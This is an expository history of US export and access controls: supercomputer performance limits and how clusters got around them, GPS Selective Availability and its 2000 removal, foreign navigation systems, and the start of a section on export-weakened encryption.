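| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Military limit of 2,000 |
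| July 1999 | 12,300 | Military limit rises to 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Advance notice only above 12,500, from August |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same limit for civilian and military buyers, from October |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | First and second tiers merge |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, doubling about every 15 months. The military limit started lower and doubled about every 11 months. GAO rated a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor at 408 MTOPS in 1998, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Desktop speed therefore doubled every 15 to 19 months. Under the 1996 rules, a Chinese university would have needed a licence for some of the 2004 desktops.

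Despite the close match, the limit rose unevenly. It stayed the same for three and a half years and then doubled about every eight months until 2002, far faster than processors were improving, because the government had also begun to count larger machines as ordinary computers. The civilian limit of July 1999 roughly matched a server with eight of the processors expected the following year, and the military limit matched one with four. In 2000 officials dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers because improved parts had made the larger server as easy to obtain as the smaller one. The limit of 2002 matched a popular server with 32 processors. From 1999 to 2002 the limit rose about 15-fold, or nearly four doublings. The fourfold increase in the number of processors accounts for two of those doublings, and faster processors account for the rest.

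By then the executive branch had lost faith in the measure. When Clinton announced the limit of 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, he said he would rather end the controls on high-performance computers altogether because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that requirement. That December the Commerce Department loosened the controls as far as it could. Computers up to 190,000 MTOPS no longer needed a licence except for export to embargoed and sanctioned countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

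### Clusters of cheap machines

Faster processors made the limits out of date. Clusters undermined the idea of having any limit, because users could assemble these parallel computers from ordinary machines joined by a network and shared software. Clusters were common by the late 1990s and cost far less than a supercomputer of similar speed.

The regulations measured the MTOPS of each machine shipped, so a buyer who wanted 50,000 MTOPS could order many small computers, each below the limit, and connect them after delivery. In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were joining weaker American computers. Buyers could also order parts, because the United States hardly controlled processors. In 2000 civilian buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS each.

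Buyers could also get around the limits by expanding a single machine, because some models let the owner add processors without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. Press reports in June 1997 said that China had bought hundreds of computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added boards to raise them above 2,000. GAO asked government agencies the following year for evidence of illegal upgrades and received none, so the reports may have been exaggerated.

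In their 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman's team proposed that officials account for expansion by judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach with every slot filled. This would not work for clusters, which have no fixed maximum. Other experts suggested controlling the high-speed switches and cables that connect the machines in a cluster, but critics replied that these were cheap and that other countries also made them.

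Like India's PARAM, clusters often delivered much less than their theoretical speed. The old vector design was still much better for some problems, but MTOPS ratings did not reflect this advantage.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States based a new measure on this difference and proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of 40 exporting countries that had followed CoCom. The group agreed in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) added the measure to American rules the following April.

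Adjusted Peak Performance counts only arithmetic on long, precise numbers, the kind that scientific simulation needs. MTOPS also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips used for sound and video, so it overstated those chips' scientific power by up to a factor of two. The new formula then multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others, weights that roughly reflect how the two designs performed in tests. The result is in weighted teraflops (a teraflops is a trillion calculations per second).

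The new limit for the third tier was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Under this limit, a vector computer needed a licence above a raw speed of about 0.83 teraflops, while a cluster of ordinary processors needed one only above 2.5 teraflops. The fastest computer in the world at the time ran at more than 90 teraflops.

The Bureau acknowledged that the limit took account of China's existing clusters, which were built from off-the-shelf parts and included some of the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, the United States stopped trying to control speed itself and concentrated on designs that a buyer could not assemble from ordinary components. It also had better evidence than in 1995. Officials had considered what third-tier countries could build for themselves, and the Defense and Energy departments had tested computers on their own workloads, although the military workloads were still American.

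### Delay, records or neither

The best evidence that the limits delayed anyone concerns the fastest machines. American companies exported 56 computers above 13,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, and only one went to the third tier. Domestic substitutes were slower. In 1998 American officials put the best Indian and Russian computers at about 2,000 MTOPS and China's at about 2,500, though China had announced one of 13,000. A Chinese or Russian laboratory that wanted a very fast computer in 1997 probably had to wait. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the licence rule, because poorer countries would have bought fewer such machines anyway. GAO found no official study of how the wait affected any weapons programme.

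The export limits caused much less delay for computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. China received 77 American high-performance computers in those 21 months, all without individual licences. The Russian laboratories got theirs illegally, and Arzamas-16 had its IBM machines for more than two years before giving them up.

The government did get a record of buyers, one of its stated aims in 1996. Manufacturers' reports let GAO count the machines each country had bought. The record was good enough to show trade between countries, but it did not reliably show who ended up with a computer, especially after a dealer had resold it. The United States got neither delay nor a record for clusters, because buyers assembled these supercomputers themselves instead of buying them whole from an exporter.

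## 1990 to 1996: how the United States degraded civilian GPS

Unlike an exported computer, GPS stayed under American control, because the US Air Force operated the satellites. Anyone in the world could use the civilian signal for free. On 25 March 1990 the Defense Department began deliberately adding an error to this signal that only authorised receivers could remove, a practice called Selective Availability (SA).

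### How a receiver finds its position

GPS uses 24 satellites, each about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth. Every satellite broadcasts a coded radio signal along with its position and the time the signal left. The receiver generates the same code and measures how far it must shift its copy to match the one arriving. That shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

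Three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but receivers have cheap ones, and a clock error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. For each satellite, therefore:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The receiver's clock error is the same in every measurement, so with four satellites the receiver can solve four equations for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error.

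GPS satellites broadcast a civilian code and a military code. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House, describes both in detail. The civilian code is only 1,023 bits long, so a receiver can find it quickly. The military code lasts a week and runs ten times as fast, which makes it more precise and harder to jam. It was also broadcast on two frequencies, while civilians got only one. By comparing two frequencies, a receiver can correct for the delay in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. From January 1994 the United States encrypted the military code, so that only receivers with secret keys could use it and an enemy could not easily imitate it.

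### Why the civilian signal was too accurate

The designers of GPS expected the military code to give positions accurate to about 10 metres and the civilian code to about 100 metres, according to *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. If they had been right, the civilian signal would have been much less accurate than the military one without any deliberate error. But in tests in the 1970s, cheap civilian receivers were accurate to 20 or 30 metres.

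The designers had probably overestimated how much the code affected accuracy. One bit of the civilian code is about 300 metres long as it travels through space, ten times the length of a military bit, so the designers expected a tenfold difference in accuracy. However, a receiver can line up two copies of a code to within a tiny fraction of a bit. By 1995 the National Research Council put the error from receiver noise at 1.5 metres, about a two-hundredth of the length of a civilian bit. Most of the remaining error came from the atmosphere and from faults in the satellites' clocks and orbit data, which shorter bits do little to reduce.

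In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended in a report that civilian GPS be limited to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Defense Department first chose 500 metres, then changed the limit to 100 metres in June 1983.

The Defense Department promised civilians a GPS signal in a notice of April 1981, according to McLaughlin (1997), *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, a paper for the US Air Force's staff college. The notice projected an accuracy of 200 metres, by a slightly different measure. People often date civilian access instead to September 1983, when President Reagan offered GPS to civilian aircraft after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner.

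The Defense Department had learned from an earlier system, Transit, which the Navy built to guide its missile submarines. The Navy coded Transit's signals to restrict access but released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure. By 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, only 800 of them military. With two separate codes, GPS could serve civilians without giving them full access.

### Dither and epsilon

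A receiver depends on the satellite to know when the signal left and where the satellite was at that moment. SA could falsify both.

"Dither" varied the satellite's clock. If the clock is wrong by 80 billionths of a second, the receiver miscalculates its distance to that satellite by 24 metres. The error kept changing, so a user could not measure it once and then subtract it. "Epsilon" put false orbit data into the satellite's message, so the receiver used the wrong location for the satellite when calculating its own position.

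The National Research Council notes that dither and epsilon affected the military code as well as the civilian one, so military receivers had to remove both errors. The Council says receivers with a security module and the right keys did so completely. The United States also gave access to allied forces under security agreements, and to a few approved civilian users.

Only the President, or the Secretary of Defense with the President's approval, could change the size of the error. The Defense Department kept the error on in peacetime because it feared that civilians would come to depend on the more accurate signal, and that a President would then be very reluctant to degrade that signal in a crisis.

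### Calculating the error

The standard formula for the accuracy of a GPS position on the ground is:

horizontal error (2drms) = 2 × HDOP × range error per satellite

- The range error is the typical error in the measured distance to one satellite, expressed as one standard deviation.
- HDOP, the horizontal dilution of precision, measures how much the satellites' arrangement magnifies that error. It is low when they are spread across the sky and high when they are bunched together.
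- 2drms is twice the root-mean-square distance between the calculated and true positions. A circle of this radius around the true position contains about 95 per cent of the receiver's results.

The National Research Council gave these typical figures, in metres except for HDOP:

| Source of error | With SA | Without SA |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Ionosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 |
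| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Range error per satellite** | **25.3** | **8.1** |
| HDOP | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Horizontal error (2drms)** | **101.2** | **32.5** |

The separate errors are unrelated and partly offset each other, so their total is the square root of the sum of their squares. With SA:

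√(24.0² + 7.0² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.7²) = 25.3 metres

The horizontal error is then 2 × 2.0 × 25.3 = 101.2 metres, close to the official figure of 100. Without SA, the range error is 8.1 metres, and the same multiplication gives a horizontal error of about 32.5 metres before rounding.

Because the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors, SA dominated it. Removing the ionospheric error entirely would have reduced the total only from 101 to 97 metres with SA on, but from about 32 to 17 metres with SA off. SA therefore also removed most of the reason to improve the rest of the civilian system.

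Measurements suggest that the 1995 error budget was about right on SA but overestimated the other errors. The National Research Council's *Airborne Geophysics and Precise Positioning* (1995) reports that when operators switched SA off on a satellite that scientists were tracking, the range error due to its clock fell from 22 metres to 0.25. At a fixed station in Kentucky in May 2000, according to the US government's *Data From the First Week*, 95 per cent of positions fell within 45 metres with SA and within 6.3 metres without it. This suggests that SA could make civilian position errors about seven times larger, while the 1995 budget implies only three times, although a fixed station probably has a better view of the sky than most users.

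### The Gulf War and Haiti

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, less than five months after SA began, and the United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia. The desert had few roads or landmarks. According to GPS World's *Lost in the desert they demanded GPS*, tank crews who had seen no need for GPS changed their minds when they found themselves more than 10 miles off course.

The US Army had few receivers. *GPS Goes to War* (Dissinger 2008), an account from the Army Heritage Museum, says it owned 500 demonstration sets when the deployment began. The Defense Department hurriedly ordered civilian receivers, which could not remove SA. Pace and colleagues put the orders at 10,000 from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan, and say nearly 90 per cent of the receivers used in the war were commercial. Dissinger counts only about 5,000 sets from the two companies in use, so some of the order may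 have gone to other services or arrived late. When the ground attack began in February 1991, only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in VII Corps, one of the Army's two main formations, had a receiver. *GPS in Peace and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that some soldiers used sets their families had sent them.

The government turned SA off in August 1990 so that these receivers would work properly, and turned it back on in July 1991. (The National Research Council says in one place that the error SA added went to zero and in another that it was very low.) SA was therefore off for everyone, including Iraq, for most of its first 15 months.

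The government switched off the degradation again in 1994, when American troops landed in Haiti. Their civilian receivers were accurate to a little over 10 metres during the operation, according to a trade magazine that McLaughlin quotes. He argues that the government was willing to give up this protection when its troops were most likely to need it because American commanders thought neither opponent could use GPS against them.

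That was probably a sound judgement in both cases, but it shows how much SA depended on the American military having enough receivers of its own. By 1993 the Defense Department was trying to fix the shortage. It ordered 13,999 portable military receivers from Rockwell Collins for $21.9 million, with options for up to 94,000 over four years. The price was under $1,600 each, partly because the large civilian market had made the components cheap.

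The war also drew civilians' attention to GPS. In late summer 1991, a few weeks after SA returned, the US government stopped requiring individual export licences for civilian receivers. Until then, more than half of American manufacturers' GPS exports had needed one. Military receivers stayed on the munitions list. The government could let civilian receivers go anywhere because it still controlled the signal they depended on.

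### How differential GPS removed the error

Civilian users didn't have the keys, but they could measure SA's effect from the ground. In differential GPS, a receiver at a known location measures the errors in the satellite signals and sends corrections to other receivers nearby. Here is how it works for one satellite, leaving aside the receivers' own clock errors:

1. Surveyors establish the exact position of a reference station.
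2. The station calculates that the satellite should be 21,000,000 metres away.
3. Its GPS receiver measures 21,000,030 metres, so the signal has an error of 30 metres.
4. The station broadcasts a correction by radio: subtract 30 metres from any distance to this satellite.
5. A boat 50 kilometres away measures its own distance to the satellite as 21,020,031 metres. It subtracts 30 and gets 21,020,001.
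6. The boat's true distance is 21,020,000 metres, so its error has fallen from 31 metres to 1.

The station does this for every satellite in view, and the boat calculates its position from the corrected distances.

The method works because most of the error is the same for both receivers. Both use signals timed by the same satellite clock, so dither shifts their measurements by the same amount. The signals also pass through much the same part of the atmosphere. The boat's position still has a small error because receiver noise and reflections from nearby objects differ between the two places.

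Epsilon cancels almost as well. Both receivers use the same false satellite position, and the satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so the error affects them nearly equally. If the position is off by 100 metres and the receivers are 100 kilometres apart, their errors differ by at most about 100 × 100 ÷ 20,000, or half a metre. This difference grows with the distance between the receivers, so a large region needs several stations.

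Corrections also go out of date. A station can include in its correction how fast the error is changing, but SA kept altering that rate, typically by 0.004 metres per second every second. The National Research Council calculated that a correction stayed accurate to within 0.2 metres for 10 seconds (from 0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × t²), compared with 22 minutes without SA.

An update every 10 seconds was easy to send by radio. Larger errors would not have helped the Defense Department, because the reference station would have measured those too. Errors that changed faster would have made the corrections expire sooner, but the department had agreed with the Department of Transportation to limit how quickly the errors changed. Even at the agreed maximum of 0.019 metres per second every second, corrections would have lasted almost five seconds by the same formula.

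Pace and colleagues report that differential GPS was typically accurate to 3 to 14 metres (2drms). The military service was specified to be accurate to about 21 metres. Differential corrections removed natural errors as well as the deliberate ones, so a civilian who received them could get a more accurate position than a soldier using the full military signal.

Surveyors were early users in the 1980s, before SA began, and companies soon sold corrections by subscription. One company, John E. Chance and Associates, used ten American reference stations and a satellite link, and claimed an accuracy of about 40 centimetres for a moving receiver. Users paid for the subscription and several hundred dollars more for equipment. The National Research Council thought many of them, such as ambulance services, would have been content with the ordinary signal if it had been accurate to 30 metres. One industry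 source complained in 1991 that the department "had people putting money into countermeasures early on" by degrading the signal in peacetime.

### The government's own correction networks

The Department of Transportation was responsible for the safety of ships and aircraft, and accuracy of 100 metres was not enough for either in tight spaces. A ship entering a harbour needed to know its position to within 8 to 20 metres. The US Coast Guard, then part of that department, built a network of radio beacons that broadcast free GPS corrections around American harbours and coasts. It declared the network operational in January 1996. The network was designed to be accurate to 10 metres, and prototypes had come close to 1 metre.

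The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in the same department, planned a larger system, the Wide Area Augmentation System, with 24 reference stations on the ground. Satellites would broadcast the stations' corrections across North America. The FAA expected to spend $400 million to $500 million and to begin service in 1997. The Army Corps of Engineers, part of the Defense Department, was also planning correction stations.

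So the government was paying both to put an error into the signal and to take it out. According to the National Research Council, the frequent corrections used up capacity that the FAA could have given to safety messages. SA also made it harder for an aircraft's receiver to detect a faulty satellite, because an error of 25 metres was normal.

SA was only one reason for these networks. Even the undegraded signal, accurate to about 30 metres, would not have met the harbour requirement. The FAA also needed rapid warnings of satellite faults, and the Council concluded that the agency would have had to build some kind of supplementary system even without SA.

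McLaughlin concedes that the arrangement looks "dysfunctional" but defends it on the grounds that a free federal service would discourage private companies from building their own networks, and the government could switch its own service off in a crisis. The Defense Department also planned to use the President's wartime powers to shut down licensed private stations in the United States, and to ask allies to adopt similar controls. But the US government had no such authority over stations in neutral or hostile countries.

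### What an adversary could have done by 1995

Even with the degraded signal, an enemy with an ordinary receiver could find positions to within 100 metres, which was accurate enough for many attacks. Pace and colleagues found that cruise missiles using this signal could hit large fixed targets such as ports and airfields, or deliver chemical or biological weapons to a city. Without GPS, a cruise missile relied on gyroscopes and motion sensors, whose errors build up in flight. Even the best set that a developing country could easily buy would become less accurate than degraded GPS after about two minutes.

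SA mattered more when the target was a single building. The RAND team estimated that a cruise missile with 125 kilograms of explosive would probably miss a wooden building with SA on and probably hit it with SA off, if the attacker knew exactly where the building was. SA made little difference to ballistic missiles such as the Scud, because GPS could improve their accuracy by 20 to 25 per cent at most. Most of their error came from engine cut-off and re-entering the atmosphere.

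An adversary that wanted better than 100 metres had several ways to get it:

- It could subscribe to a commercial correction service. These already covered most of the populated world.
- It could pick up corrections from a neighbour's civilian beacons. The RAND team calculated that 13 transmitters of 120 watts each could cover much of Northeast Asia, with a longer range at night. Bombing a neutral country's navigation beacons to stop this could have widened the war.
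- It could build its own station. The National Research Council said that such a station was small and cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could transmit in short bursts that were hard to detect.
- It could use GLONASS, the Russian equivalent of GPS, which Russia expected to complete in 1995. Its civilian signal had no deliberate error and was about as accurate as GPS without SA. In export-control terms, this was foreign availability.

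The Defense Department replied that using corrections took skill and effort, so an enemy would more likely settle for the uncorrected civilian signal. It also argued that American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The Council answered that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could add a correction receiver, and it recommended turning SA off.

The Council's argument was more convincing about capable states. Pace and colleagues thought that where correction networks existed, an adversary could, within 12 to 18 months, field weapons that used them. The department's argument was stronger for a militia or a poorly equipped army with a few shop-bought receivers, though such a force would rarely have had a weapon accurate enough for the difference between 30 and 100 metres to matter. Neither study identified a country that had built a weapon guided by differential GPS to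 get round SA.

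## 1996 to 2007: why the degradation of GPS ended and what replaced it

In 1995 the US government was still adding the error called Selective Availability (SA) to the civilian signal, although differential GPS could remove it. Two studies that year advised the government on what to do about SA. They agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly about timing.

### The two studies of 1995

The National Research Council recommended setting Selective Availability (SA) to zero immediately and deactivating it after three years. Until then, the President and the Secretary of Defense would be able to restore it. The Council expected continued reliance on SA to fail, and proposed that American forces instead jam the civilian signal around a battlefield. They would use the encrypted military signal on the second GPS frequency, which carried no civilian signal.

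Under this plan, jamming the civilian code would also make it hard for American military receivers to start. They first locked on to that short code and used it to find their place in the much longer military one. The Council wanted new receivers that could find the military code directly. It thought the technology was available and that the armed forces could write the procedures and train for them in under three years. But it admitted that in 1995 the United States had no adequate means of stopping an enemy from using GPS.

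The RAND team agreed that SA was losing its value but, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, did not recommend abandoning it. The team wanted officials to decide only after the military had developed countermeasures, and suggested discouraging other agencies and friendly countries from broadcasting corrections from space in the meantime. It considered the threat manageable because GPS-guided weapons could kill Americans and destroy property but were very unlikely to stop the United States from winning a regional war.

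Pace and colleagues at RAND also warned that the United States could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of its investment if it became "an unreliable steward for GPS". They suggested that the President issue a formal statement of policy. A separate report by the Council and the National Academy of Public Administration directly blamed SA for distrust of GPS abroad. The journalist Ramon Lopez quoted its finding that some foreign governments were "understandably reluctant" to commit to GPS while the Defense Department could alter its accuracy.

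The armed services opposed ending SA because they feared that an enemy would attach civilian receivers to its weapons and match American precision. The Defense Department had two good arguments for keeping SA in 1995. It doubted that most enemies would use corrections, and SA worked everywhere without local equipment, while its replacement did not yet exist. But the lack of a replacement was an argument for building one quickly, and the department had little reason to hurry as long as SA stayed on.

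### A promise with a deadline

President Clinton signed a directive on GPS in March 1996. According to the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), the United States intended to end SA "within a decade", leaving its forces time to prepare. From 2000 the President would decide every year whether to keep it, on the advice of the Secretary of Defense and other officials. Clinton also promised civilians a continuous worldwide signal without user fees, and told the Defense Department to find ways of preventing hostile use that would not unduly disrupt civilian use.

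This policy was a compromise between the two studies. Like RAND, the administration wanted countermeasures first, but it also set a date by which the military had to be ready. FlightGlobal reported that the American GPS industry's trade group welcomed the policy and said foreign customers could now invest with confidence.

### How the decision came early

In December 1998 Arthur Money, a senior Defense Department official, asked the military's Joint Staff to plan the end of SA. Money said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000) that the review took 14 months and involved all four services and several intelligence agencies. He said the only thing that had held up the decision was the final test of a way to deny GPS to an enemy, which took place shortly before the Joint Staff reported in February 2000.

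Hans Binnendijk, who worked at the National Security Council from 1999, gave the White House more of the credit. In an interview published in ADST's *The Un-Dithering* (2020), he recalled that a long talk with James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, convinced him of the civilian potential of GPS. The White House then asked the Defense Department whether it could protect itself in another way, and the department replied that it could jam the signal regionally with "a fairly small and simple device". By his account, this brought the end of SA forward by about five years. Money's review had started before Binnendijk took his post, so the White House probably sped up a process already under way.

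In declassified memos from April 2000 (Clinton Library, 2026), advisers told the President that Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed SA's "minimal military utility". The library has withheld the reasoning in Cohen's memo, but a note by two White House staff members mentions a recent threat assessment, which found that enemy weapons using GPS for targeting "have not materialized as expected".

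This finding may mean that SA discouraged such weapons, or that they were harder to build than American planners had feared. The second explanation seems more likely, because an enemy able to build a guided weapon could have bought or broadcast corrections, and the assessment evidently found few signs of enemies using GPS for targeting at all. Ending SA in 1995 would probably have done the United States little harm, though officials could not have been sure of that at the time.

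An early draft of the memo to the President also included the argument that other methods already gave very precise positions despite SA, but an editor crossed this out. The final memo focused on low risk, civilian benefits and the new ability to jam. Differential GPS had weakened the case for SA, but officials did not give it as their reason in the end.

Clinton approved switching off SA on 28 April 2000, and the Air Force did so on the night of 1 May. He ordered the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent SA from being reactivated. His advisers had explained that removing SA would be expensive and that it might be useful against a sudden, unexpected threat. The government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, written for the announcement, said that the United States did not intend "to ever use SA on the civil signal again".

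### What civilians gained

Officials said that accuracy would improve from 100 metres to between 10 and 20. The fixed station in Kentucky did better, at 6.3 metres. This was consistent with the National Research Council's 1995 report that recent measurements with SA off ranged from 5 to 10 metres.

The improvement mattered most where an error of 100 metres could place a user on the wrong street. Car navigation systems had previously been off by a block or two at times and could not determine which of two parallel highways a car was on. Ambulance crews could now see which side of a divided road they needed to reach, and railway yards and trucking companies could pick out individual vehicles without paying for corrections.

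The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users worldwide and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. These figures show how much business depended on GPS by then, but not how much SA had cost. An industry group had forecast equipment sales of $8.5 billion for 2000, so the market seems to have grown about as fast as expected with SA on.

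The government also did not save the cost of its own correction networks, because ships and aircraft still needed them. The Department of Transportation was spending $100 million to $120 million on the networks that year, compared with about $500 million for GPS itself. The savings went mainly to users who could manage with accuracy of 10 or 20 metres.

### Jamming a region instead of degrading the world

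GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited tests in which a one-watt jammer disrupted a commercial receiver 22 kilometres away. A 1,000-watt jammer could be small enough for one person to carry.

Arthur Money would not explain how the American method worked or how large an area it covered. When a reporter asked about Kosovo, he said that jamming in the Balkans would not affect users in Berlin, Frankfurt or Athens. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that the military had shown it could block GPS in a single region and would do so when national security was under threat.

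Regional denial therefore affects far fewer people than SA did, but it can affect them much more severely. Under SA, the crew of a fishing boat could still find their position to within 100 metres, while a crew close to a jammer may get no position at all. SA needed only a command to the satellites, but jamming takes equipment and people near the battlefield, and an enemy can look for the transmitter and attack it.

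The plan to modernise GPS made jamming more complicated. The government had promised civilians two more signals, one of them on the second frequency, which the National Research Council had wanted to keep for American forces. Once civilians could use both frequencies, jamming only the first would no longer block civilian use. The United States responded with a new military signal that concentrates its power in frequencies on either side of the civilian signal, so that a jammer can block the civilian signal and leave the military one usable.

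### What stayed restricted

Clinton's order left the military signal encrypted. After May 2000 a good civilian receiver could be roughly as accurate as a military one in ordinary conditions, so the main advantage of military receivers was that they were more likely to keep working under attack.

Some receivers also remained under export control. The US Munitions List, which covers military exports, included receivers that could decrypt the military signal and those designed to work above 60,000 feet at 1,000 knots or more. Airliners fly lower and slower than that, but long-range missiles normally reach such heights and speeds. The US government restricted the receivers because it could not stop a missile from picking up a signal that was open to everyone.

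The United States kept SA off even after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. But the satellites could still produce the error, and foreign users had only an American promise not to turn SA back on.

In September 2007 President Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation to stop buying satellites with Selective Availability, so the next generation, GPS III, would not have it. In *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007), the department acknowledged that this would not materially improve performance. The purpose was to remove "a source of uncertainty" that had worried civilian users for some time. To make its promise more convincing, the United States had to give up the means to break it. The feature would disappear gradually, as new satellites replaced old ones.

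### Europe's reasons for Galileo

In 1995 the National Research Council suggested that ending SA might keep rival navigation systems from being built. In a 2000 memo, Clinton's advisers wrote that a decision at that point might influence the Europeans, who were considering their own system, Galileo, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Three days after Clinton approved the change, a Commerce Department official told reporters that other countries' systems were "not really a driver" of the decision. Binnendijk later said that American business was by far the biggest reason and Galileo a secondary one. His account fits the memo better than the official's denial does.

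It did not work, and the European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) helps explain why. The Commission, the executive body of the European Union, listed its objections to relying on foreign systems in the executive summary:

- Europe would not control a system on which the safety of its transport depended.
- Users might face changes in the service or high charges, and by then it could be too late to build an alternative.
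- European companies would be at a disadvantage in a market that might be worth €40 billion by 2005.

The Commission also complained about gaps in GPS coverage and poor reception in cities and the far north. It had asked to share control of GPS, but the United States refused, mainly for military reasons. The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

The summary does not mention SA, though a fear of "changes in the service" could include it. The Commission was writing three years after the United States promised to end SA, and probably expected the error to be gone before Galileo was ready. Turning SA off early did not address the concerns about control, fees or industry. The announcement even drew attention to control, since officials said they could now deny GPS to a whole region.

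SA may still have contributed to European distrust. McGee (1999), an American officer, wrote in *Global Positioning System Selective Availability* that foreign governments hesitated to rely on a system that the US military operated with a deliberate, variable error, and that some feared dependence would give the United States some control over them. SA was daily evidence that the United States put its own military needs first. Ending it in 1995, before Europe had worked out its plans, might have had more effect than ending it in 2000.

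Europe had considered placing an encrypted Galileo signal on top of the new American military one, so that the United States could not jam Galileo without also jamming its own military signal. In June 2004, the United States and the European Union signed an agreement on signal designs that kept these signals apart. They agreed on a common design for a civilian signal in July 2007, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS 21st Century Milestones (2001-2008)*. The first experimental Galileo satellite was launched in December 2005, more than five years after SA ended, the European Commission (2007) reported.

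### BeiDou and the Kargil story

The evidence about other countries' motives is thinner. The Indian air-power institute CAPS (2021) wrote that America's power to degrade or deny GPS spurred the Soviet Union, the European Union and China to build their own systems. SA can't have prompted the Soviet system, however, because the Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellites in 1982, eight years before SA began.

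SA's deliberate error is a more plausible motive for China, which started its BeiDou programme in 1994, while SA was on, and launched the first two satellites in late 2000. But these dates also fit a general wish for independence from a military rival. China expanded BeiDou into a worldwide system long after SA ended, so SA cannot have been its only reason. A Chinese planning document from the early 1990s would be much better evidence than a foreign institute's summary written decades later.

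In 1999 Indian and Pakistani troops fought in the mountains near Kargil, in Kashmir. C3S, another Indian research institute, states as fact that India asked the United States for GPS data during the war and that the United States refused. Many accounts say this is why India built its own regional system, now called NavIC.

No public document seems to support this. Lele (2016), answering a reader's question for an Indian defence institute, said that open sources contained no official information about any such refusal, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites the Times of India, which wrote in April 2014, 15 years after the war, that the United States had reportedly denied India "vital satellite information".

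The story is also hard to reconcile with how GPS worked. India did not need to request the civilian signal, because any receiver sold in shops could pick it up, and the United States could not apply SA to one country alone. Indian pilots also used GPS in the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012) describes MiG-21 crews bombing at night with stopwatches and GPS receivers, and credits GPS-aided bombing from safer heights with much of the air force's improvement.

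The United States might have refused India something other than GPS, such as keys to the military signal or satellite photographs of Pakistani positions. According to C3S's own account, the data would have helped India detect Pakistani troops, but GPS can't do that because it only gives users their own position. People retelling the story might therefore have changed a refusal of photographs into a refusal of GPS, but this is a guess.

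India approved its system in 2006, at an initial cost of $210 million, according to The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*. That was seven years after Kargil and six years after SA ended. C3S quotes S. Ramakrishnan, the director of an Indian space centre, as saying that some countries "can deny you the service in times of conflict". The United States still operated the satellites, so his concern would have applied even with SA off, and even if it had never refused India anything.

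## 1992 to 2000: encryption software weakened for export

An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and a reader needs the right key to unscramble it. If the program is well designed, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until readable text appears. Programmers measure key length in bits, or binary digits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

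For most of the 1990s, the US government let software companies export encryption freely only if it used short keys. Americans could buy encryption with keys of any length. The GPS error disappeared as soon as the Air Force switched it off, but the weakened encryption was built into programs on other people's computers and was still causing security problems in 2015.

### Why the United States treated encryption as a weapon

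For decades after the Second World War, governments and armies bought nearly all encryption equipment, and the United States classed all of it as munitions. It kept this classification long after banks and businesses began to need encryption, according to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. (Both worked for Sun Microsystems, one of the computer makers that had complained to Congress about export controls.)

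The government mainly wanted to preserve its ability to eavesdrop abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and a State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information the United States needed. Officials could not separate civilian from military products by the strength of their encryption, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

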